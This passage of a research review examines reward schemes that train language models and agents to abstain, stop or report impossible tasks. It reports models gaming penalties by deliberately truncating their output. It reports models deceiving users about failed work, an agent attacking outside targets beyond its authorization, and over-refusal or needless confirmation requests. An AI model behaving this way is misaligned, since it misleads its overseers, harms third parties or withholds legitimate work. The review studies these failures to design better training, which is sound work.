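| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Pass/fail reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

*KARL* kept more correct answers than the ternary reward but far fewer than the pass/fail reward. It abstained on some questions that the model could have learned to answer.

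The first stage can't use the pass/fail score alone. When Gao and colleagues tried this, Llama completely stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, when abstentions could earn +1, so its final abstention rate was 0.0%. This complicates the idea of teaching an agent to solve tasks first and rewarding it for stopping later, because the agent must still stop sometimes after the first stage for the second to reinforce stopping.

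*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining continuously. It sets the reward to 1 − 2*p̂*, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct. The reward is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

The threshold is still *p̂* = 0.5, as in the ternary scheme, because an attempt's average score, 2*p̂* − 1, equals the reward for abstaining only at that value. At every other value of *p̂*, the difference between the two scores is twice as large as in the ternary scheme, so *TIAR* pushes the model harder towards the same decision.

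Using this reward directly also changed the group's average and spread, which weakened the reinforcement of correct answers on hard questions. Accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the ordinary ternary advantages first, then add 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention. In a group with one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, *p̂* is 0.2, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.54 to 1.14. If all eight responses abstain, *p̂* can't be calculated, so the method can't correct a model that has already collapsed into always abstaining.

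*TIAR* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. With Llama, its reward beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, on a score that combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. If each dataset were a coin flip, a result at least that good would occur about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Because each result also comes from a single training run, this is weak evidence that *TIAR*'s reward improves on the ternary one.

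### Penalties that lengthen the run

Chen and Li argue for keeping the pass/fail score during training. They tested models on maths problems with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. When a model had used up its allowance for thinking, the software made it stop and write an answer with the remaining tokens. If the model ran out of tokens before finishing the answer, the run counted as a truncation and scored 0.

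They trained Qwen3-8B for 50 steps on 400 problems with four reward schemes. A correct answer always scored 1. The table shows results on 500 new problems with the 4,000-token limit.

| Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| Penalty of 0.25 for a wrong answer | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty of 1 for a wrong answer | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
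| Penalty of 1, with an option to abstain | 33.4% | 18.2% | 44.8% | 0.6% |

The penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced correct answers by more than a quarter. Truncation rose from 36.1% to 58.2%, and the average output grew from 3,423 to 3,628 tokens. Running out of budget had become a way to avoid the penalty. In groups with no correct answer, a truncated run scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so training reinforced truncation.

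An option to abstain didn't solve this. Abstaining and running out of tokens both scored 0, so the reward didn't favor abstaining. The model abstained on 0.6% of the problems and ran out of tokens on 44.8%. On a harder set, Omni-MATH, it abstained on 10.0%, but it also solved fewer problems than with either penalty alone. An agent is in a similar situation when an honest report of failure scores the same as using up its budget. Chen and Li note that a reward for explicit refusal would break the tie, but they didn't test one.

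In a simple mathematical model, a penalty can prevent learning. A solver that attempts fewer problems has fewer successes to learn from, so its accuracy improves more slowly, which further discourages attempts. In one example, the penalty is 1 and the solver starts out right on 20% of its attempts. It eventually learns to solve the problems if it begins by attempting half of them, but if it begins with a quarter, its attempts fall to zero before it becomes accurate enough. With a pass/fail score, the solver in this model always recovers.

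The experiments were limited to maths problems answered in a single response, and the penalty runs used one random seed each, compared with two for the pass/fail reward. But the results are a warning against using penalties to shorten agents' runs. If a wrong patch scores −1 and truncation scores 0, an agent with a doubtful patch can expect a higher score from letting its budget run out than from submitting.

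### Separating solving from stopping

Developers can train a model to answer as well as it can and decide separately when to use its answers, instead of rewarding abstention. Chen and Li do this with a filter. After training the model with the pass/fail score, they freeze it and average how improbable it rated the least probable tenth of the tokens in its answer. An unusually high average suggests that the answer is wrong, so the filter withholds it.

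The cut-off is set using problems with known answers. For example, to keep wrong submissions at or below 6.5% on average, a filter set on 300 problems can let through at most 18 wrong answers. With this target, the filtered model submitted correct answers to 33.9% of the 500 test problems and wrong answers to 7.1%. Both figures are better than for the unfiltered model trained with a penalty of 1.

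Giving the penalty models the same kind of filter narrowed the gap but didn't close it at 4,000 tokens. On Omni-MATH with 8,000 tokens, the filtered pass/fail model instead kept 4 percentage points fewer correct answers than the filtered penalty model. Training with the pass/fail score therefore doesn't always produce answers that are easier to filter.

Che and colleagues also remove abstention from training. Their model must answer every training question and report its confidence, and it earns points for both correct answers and accurate confidence. If only accurate confidence earned points, a model that is right 30% of the time could improve its score by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. After training, the model abstains when its confidence is below a chosen threshold.

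The smaller Qwen model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so it's unclear whether training would work as well on confidence the model states in words.

Both methods act after the model has finished its answer, so they save no work on a hopeless problem. Davidov and colleagues' method can stop a run partway through. Their probe, the small network described earlier, estimates the model's chance of success at every token, and the system ends the run when the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. The model doesn't need retraining.

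Qwen2.5 solved 43% of olympiad maths problems without the probe. When the system quit on 90% of the problems, the model solved 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the best other method tested. At that quitting rate, the system saved 92–95% as many tokens as a method that decides from the question alone, before the model has written anything. When the system quit on only 10% of problems, it saved 63–86% as many.

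This rule makes the ideal agent from the earlier example stop before the deadline, which a reward for stopping couldn't do. As before, 70% of tasks are solvable and each attempt at a solvable task has a 2% chance of success. With a budget of 1,000 free attempts and a reward of 0.2, the rule ends the run after 111 failures, because the chance of eventual success has dropped below 20%. The agent then solves 62.6% of its tasks with an average of about 65 attempts per task, instead of 70.0% with about 335.

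This depends on estimating the chance of success after many failures, but the probe's results come from single solutions to maths problems. There is some evidence that a model can retain useful information after training has changed its behaviour. When one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic models had collapsed into giving the unchecked verdict, a simple probe of its activations could still predict whether the verdict was true.

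### Which schemes shorten futile work

None of the seven papers in this section tested a multi-step agent. The closest evidence comes from two systems described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent that refused more questions when refusals earned a reward, but they didn't measure whether it gave up sooner. Golubev and colleagues penalized extra turns when training their coding agent, but didn't test whether this reduced retries on impossible tasks.

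| Scheme | Effect on a long, futile run | Effect on solving | Tested on a multi-step agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stopping | Replaces a guess or truncation with a report; an ideal agent still waits until the deadline | Fewer correct answers as the reward rises | Yes, on search, but not for run length |
| Penalty for a wrong final submission | Discourages guessing; can lengthen the run if truncation avoids the penalty | Fewer correct answers | No |
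| Penalty for each extra turn | Shortens the run if large enough | Can cut off late solutions | Yes, on coding, but not for futile retries |
| Filter on finished answers | Changes only what the user receives | Solver unchanged, but the filter withholds some correct answers | No |
| Quitting when the estimated chance of success is low | Shortens the run | Loses solutions that would have recovered | No |

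A reward for stopping might work better on a trained agent than on an ideal one. On an impossible task, the algorithm reinforces stopping whenever it occurs, as long as it scores higher than truncation. An agent with a 5% chance of stopping after each turn would run for about 20 turns on average and reach a 100-turn limit in only 0.6% of its runs. It would earn the reward almost every time without learning to wait for the limit.

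But the same tendency would make the agent quit many solvable tasks too early, and training on those tasks would push it to wait longer before quitting. If the agent can see how many turns it has left, it could learn to report failure only on the last one. A small deduction for each turn would remove the benefit of waiting when it can't solve the task. To test whether the deduction is necessary, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without it, keep the reward for stopping fixed, and compare how many turns each version uses on unsolvable tasks.

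## Impossible tasks in the training set

A reward for stopping applies to every task, including those where stopping is a mistake. Developers can instead add impossible tasks to the training set and reward the agent for reporting that they are impossible. Shi and colleagues did this with unanswerable maths questions, and refusals rose sharply. Long agentic tasks are harder to grade this way because it is less clear which ones are impossible.

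### Broken, unsolvable and too hard

A task is broken if something in its setup prevents a solution, as when the test for the date bug needs a server that no longer exists. A task is unsolvable if it has no solution even in a working setup, as when the agent is asked to prove a false statement. Other tasks may have a solution that the current model can't find but a later version might.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tests when agents should act and when they should abstain, does not count such overly hard tasks as infeasible. Under its definition, feasibility depends only on the task and its environment, so an agent can fail a feasible task. Evidence that a task is infeasible may be in the instructions or appear only during the work, for example when a file that looked usable turns out not to be.

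Broken tasks are easiest to label when the developer broke them on purpose. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* runs several agents on each task, finds the tools that every successful run used, and removes them. The grader then doesn't have to judge whether the task is possible. The label could still be wrong, because an agent might find a route that none of the earlier runs took. *Agentic Self-Awareness* also requires the agent to identify what is blocking it, which a grader can compare with the planted fault.

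Confirming that a task is unsolvable requires a proof. A program can try every combination in a small number puzzle, and a counterexample shows that a proposed theorem is false, but most software tasks allow neither method.

A grader can identify tasks that are too hard only by sampling attempts and counting successes. Guan and colleagues treat a puzzle as solvable if the model gets it right more than half the time. That label depends on the model and its budget, and it can become wrong as the model improves. In *KnowRL* (2025), the model generated tasks that it predicted to be feasible or infeasible, and the researchers checked the initial examples by hand. Such labels take little effort to produce, but a model that misjudges its limits will also mislabel its training tasks.

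### What a correct report is worth

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for solving a task or correctly reporting that it is impossible, and 0 otherwise. After some failures, the agent estimates a probability *m* that the task is impossible. Reporting this now has an expected reward of *m*.

The agent could instead make one more free attempt and report only if that fails. If the task is impossible, the attempt fails and the report still earns 1, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. If the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability *h*, the agent earns 1 for the solution. The total is

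***m* + *h*.**

Waiting is therefore better whenever *h* is above zero. In the earlier example, 70% of tasks are solvable and each attempt at a solvable task has a 2% chance of success. At the start, reporting is worth 0.300 and trying once more is worth 0.314. After 188 failures, the values are 0.950 and 0.951, so the agent should keep trying until the deadline and then report.

The reward does improve how the run ends. Under a pass/fail score, an agent at its deadline loses nothing by submitting a guess. With this reward, it should report instead if *m* is higher than the chance that the guess passes.

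Shortening the run also requires a penalty for each attempt. If the penalty is *c*, another attempt is worthwhile when *h* is above *c*, and the same rule applies when stopping earns nothing. A flat reward for stopping makes the agent stop slightly earlier, because the agent gives up that reward if it solves the task. A reward for correct reports doesn't have this effect, because it is never available on a task the agent could have solved.

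| Scoring, when a correct report earns 1 | When the agent should report |
|---|---|
| No cost per attempt | at the deadline |
| Deduction of 0.001 per attempt | after 188 failures |
| The same deduction, and −1 for a false report | after 224 failures |
| Deduction of 0.001 per attempt, on impossible tasks only | after 191 failures |
| Discount of 0.99 per attempt | after 76 failures |

A penalty for false reports makes the agent wait longer, because another attempt might solve the task and also prevent a false report. The discount has a strong effect because it reduces the value of a report that is already likely to be correct. With a flat reward of 0.2 for stopping and the same discount, the agent stopped only after 138 failures.

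Developers who know which tasks are impossible can apply the deduction only to those. The agent's expected loss per attempt is then *m* × *c*, which is small while the task still seems solvable. The agent stops at almost the same point as it would with a deduction on all tasks, but late solutions to solvable tasks keep their full reward. *Agentic Self-Awareness* also marks where decisive evidence first becomes available. A grader could start counting attempts there to avoid penalizing the agent for investigating.

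A trained agent may respond more strongly than the ideal one. If three of eight rollouts correctly report that a task is impossible and five run out of budget, the three get an advantage of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77. Under a pass/fail score, all eight would get an advantage of zero.

### Turning failed attempts into refusals

Guan and colleagues tested a version of this remedy for tasks that are too hard for the model. In their main task, Countdown, the model must combine all the given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They varied the difficulty by giving it three to eight numbers.

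They first examined how untrained models fail. With eight numbers, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers more than 65% of the time. Inviting models to admit defeat made DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model refuse more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never refused. Between 57% and 68% of failures were plausible solutions with a subtle error, such as using a number twice. In another 30–40%, the model kept proposing new combinations, much like an agent that keeps retrying. One such run stopped only at the 32,000-token limit. In the remaining failures, the model repeated the same steps.

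When invited to refuse, Qwen3-32B attempted a puzzle it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve in 3.4%. It did worse on hard puzzles, refusing only about 30% of those it couldn't solve and also about 10% of those it could. Its attempts at puzzles it couldn't solve used two to three times as many tokens as its refusals.

Their training method, CaRL, combines the ternary reward with artificial refusals. When the model gives a wrong answer, the researchers keep its reasoning up to the final answer and insert an apology saying it can't solve the problem. The model then adds a summary of how far it got. The researchers add this altered response, which scores 0, to the group alongside the original, which scores −1.

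Adding artificial refusals to a group gives training something to reinforce when the model never refuses on its own. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, every response gets an advantage of zero under the ternary reward alone. Adding eight refusals brings the average reward to −0.5, so each refusal gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If one response is correct and seven are wrong, each refusal still gets about 0.63. Refusals fall below average only when more than half of the original responses are correct.

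Guan and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 puzzles at each of three difficulty levels, then tested them on new Countdown puzzles and on Sudoku, which the models had not trained on. In the table, all remaining responses were wrong.

| Model and training | Countdown: correct | Countdown: refused | Sudoku: correct | Sudoku: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 59.7% | 13.9% | 46.9% | 10.6% |
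| Binary reward | 64.1% | 0.3% | 43.3% | 13.1% |
| Ternary reward | 62.7% | 0.5% | 44.6% | 12.1% |
| Imitation | 59.1% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 46.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 63.3% | 7.9% | 50.8% | 18.6% |
| Binary reward | 56.4% | 2.2% | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| Ternary reward | 68.2% | 24.6% | 48.4% | 14.0% |
| Imitation | 63.1% | 31.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 44.9% | 38.9% |

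The binary reward nearly eliminated refusals on Countdown, as premise 4 predicts. The evidence for premise 5 is mixed, because refusals on Sudoku fell in the larger model but rose slightly in the smaller one.

On its own, the ternary reward worked only for the larger model. Guan and colleagues say it failed for the smaller one because there were too few refusals during training. But the smaller model refused 13.9% of the test puzzles before training, so if it refused as often when training began, too few refusals can't be the whole explanation.

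CaRL cut wrong answers on Countdown puzzles to below 2% in both models without reducing the number of correct ones. In the smaller model, it also cut wrong answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 40% to 23%, while correct answers fell only from 59.9% to 58.3%. The published scores imply that this model refused about 19% of GPQA questions after training.

The artificial refusals come after all the failed reasoning, so they don't directly teach the model when to end a run, only how. Responses still became somewhat shorter. On the hardest puzzles, the smaller model averaged 6,156 tokens with CaRL and 7,042 with the ternary reward alone. On GPQA, its responses were 25% shorter than before training. The reward didn't penalize token use, but a response that hit the token limit presumably counted as wrong, which would favour refusing before then. All these tasks need a single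 response without tools, so the results don't show when an agent would stop after repeated failures in a sandbox.

### OpenAI's training on infeasible tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes similar training for a released model. The company trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have, or were too large for it. In other tasks, a web browser returned errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there.

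The model misled users less often than its predecessor, o3. Its rate of deceptive responses was 17%, down from 47%, on coding tasks, 11%, down from 61%, when browsing tools were broken, and 9%, down from 87%, when images were missing. On AbstentionBench, the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, it declined 53% of unanswerable questions, up only from 44%. The two models differ in more than this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

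These tests measured whether the model told the truth about failing, not how long it worked first. A model can also detect a missing image or broken tool almost immediately, as in the short tasks on which 1a3orn expects agents to learn to report problems. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym. OpenAI hasn't said whether the research model behind most of that activity had the same training, so it's unclear whether the model lacked that training or the training didn't carry over to much longer tasks.

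Some impossible tasks enter training by accident. According to OpenAI, an agent in May 2026 needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. *What Happened*, a newsletter commentary on the incident, argues that agents had no way to earn a reward by pointing out such errors. OpenAI has not published the reward function, which would show whether this is true.

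In August, OpenAI announced a plan to reward justified stops. The plan relies on graders that assess how an agent handled a task as well as whether it completed it. The company released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. It also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra at maximum reasoning effort, and failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often.

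OpenAI also changed Astra's pretraining data, so these improvements can't be credited to the graders alone. The tests also don't measure how soon an agent gives up.

In a closely related test, Astra often reasoned about whether its task was intentionally impossible. If training includes many intentionally impossible tasks, a model might raise its estimate of *m* because it recognizes a test, not because its attempts keep failing. It might then keep trying on real tasks that broke by accident.

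The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less reassuring results, also published in the system card. It put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it's unclear how it would behave in a real one.

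### Faulty tasks in coding benchmarks

Rewarding agents for correctly reporting impossible tasks requires accurate labels, and recent audits show that even carefully made tasks are often faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 coding tasks that people had reviewed by hand (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The company had audited 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which means at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty.

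OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted that advice after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and two separate reviews followed. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

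The investigator agents could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts. This helped them tell broken tasks from hard ones, because a vague instruction is often clear to someone who knows the project's conventions. They looked for tests that require unstated implementation details, prompts that omit or contradict the tests' requirements, and tests that check too little.

Agents can still pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they pass at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little make passing easier. On such a task, an agent could correctly report the fault or ignore it and pass, and a pass/fail grader rewards only the second choice.

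The fault rate could be higher or lower in training sets than in benchmarks. Developers need far more training tasks and can't have five engineers review each one, which could make it higher, but they often discard tasks that their agent never solves, which removes many impossible ones. If an impossible task remains and is labelled "solvable", an agent is penalized for correctly reporting that it can't be done. Solvable tasks can also be labelled impossible, as some of Shi and colleagues' altered maths problems were.

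### The risk of calling hard tasks impossible

An agent rewarded for reporting impossible tasks might start reporting hard ones as impossible too. Suppose it can't tell them apart and uses the same stopping logit for every task. Let *q* be its probability of stopping and *p* its chance of solving a solvable task if it continues. Without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, each solvable task pushes the logit down by *p* *q*(1 − *q*), and each impossible task pushes it up by *q*(1 − *q*). These balance when there are *p* impossible tasks for every solvable one. If *p* is 20%, training on more than one impossible task for every five solvable ones would teach the agent to report every task as impossible.

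Models can tell some impossible tasks from solvable ones, as most of the models in Shi and colleagues' experiment did. But models that learn to refuse may refuse too often. Guan and colleagues' imitation-trained models learned sensible refusals on Countdown, then refused more than 90% of Sudoku puzzles. CaRL avoided that collapse. With CaRL, the larger model lost about six points on Sudoku, but refusals may not be the cause, because it lost even more under the binary reward, which didn't increase refusals.

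A milder form of excessive caution is asking for unnecessary confirmation. OpenAI found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking and now tests its models for it. OpenAI doesn't attribute it to training on infeasible tasks, but an agent rewarded for asking for clarification could plausibly learn to ask too often.

One of Guan and colleagues' own examples shows how easily a report of failure can become a false claim. The model had to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. After CaRL training, it reported that it had found no valid expression and said that further exploration would be unproductive. A solution exists:

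(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 151.

The model's statement that it hadn't found an expression was true, but a claim that the puzzle was impossible would have been false. "I couldn't solve this" is true after any failure, so a large reward for it would encourage quitting. A grader should give a large reward for "This can't be solved" only if the agent identifies a fault in the task that the grader can confirm.

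Developers could make false reports less attractive by including both the working and the broken version of each task, so that the agent has to find the fault to know which one it has. They could also keep the tasks that an early version of the model was right to give up on, and check whether later versions still try them.
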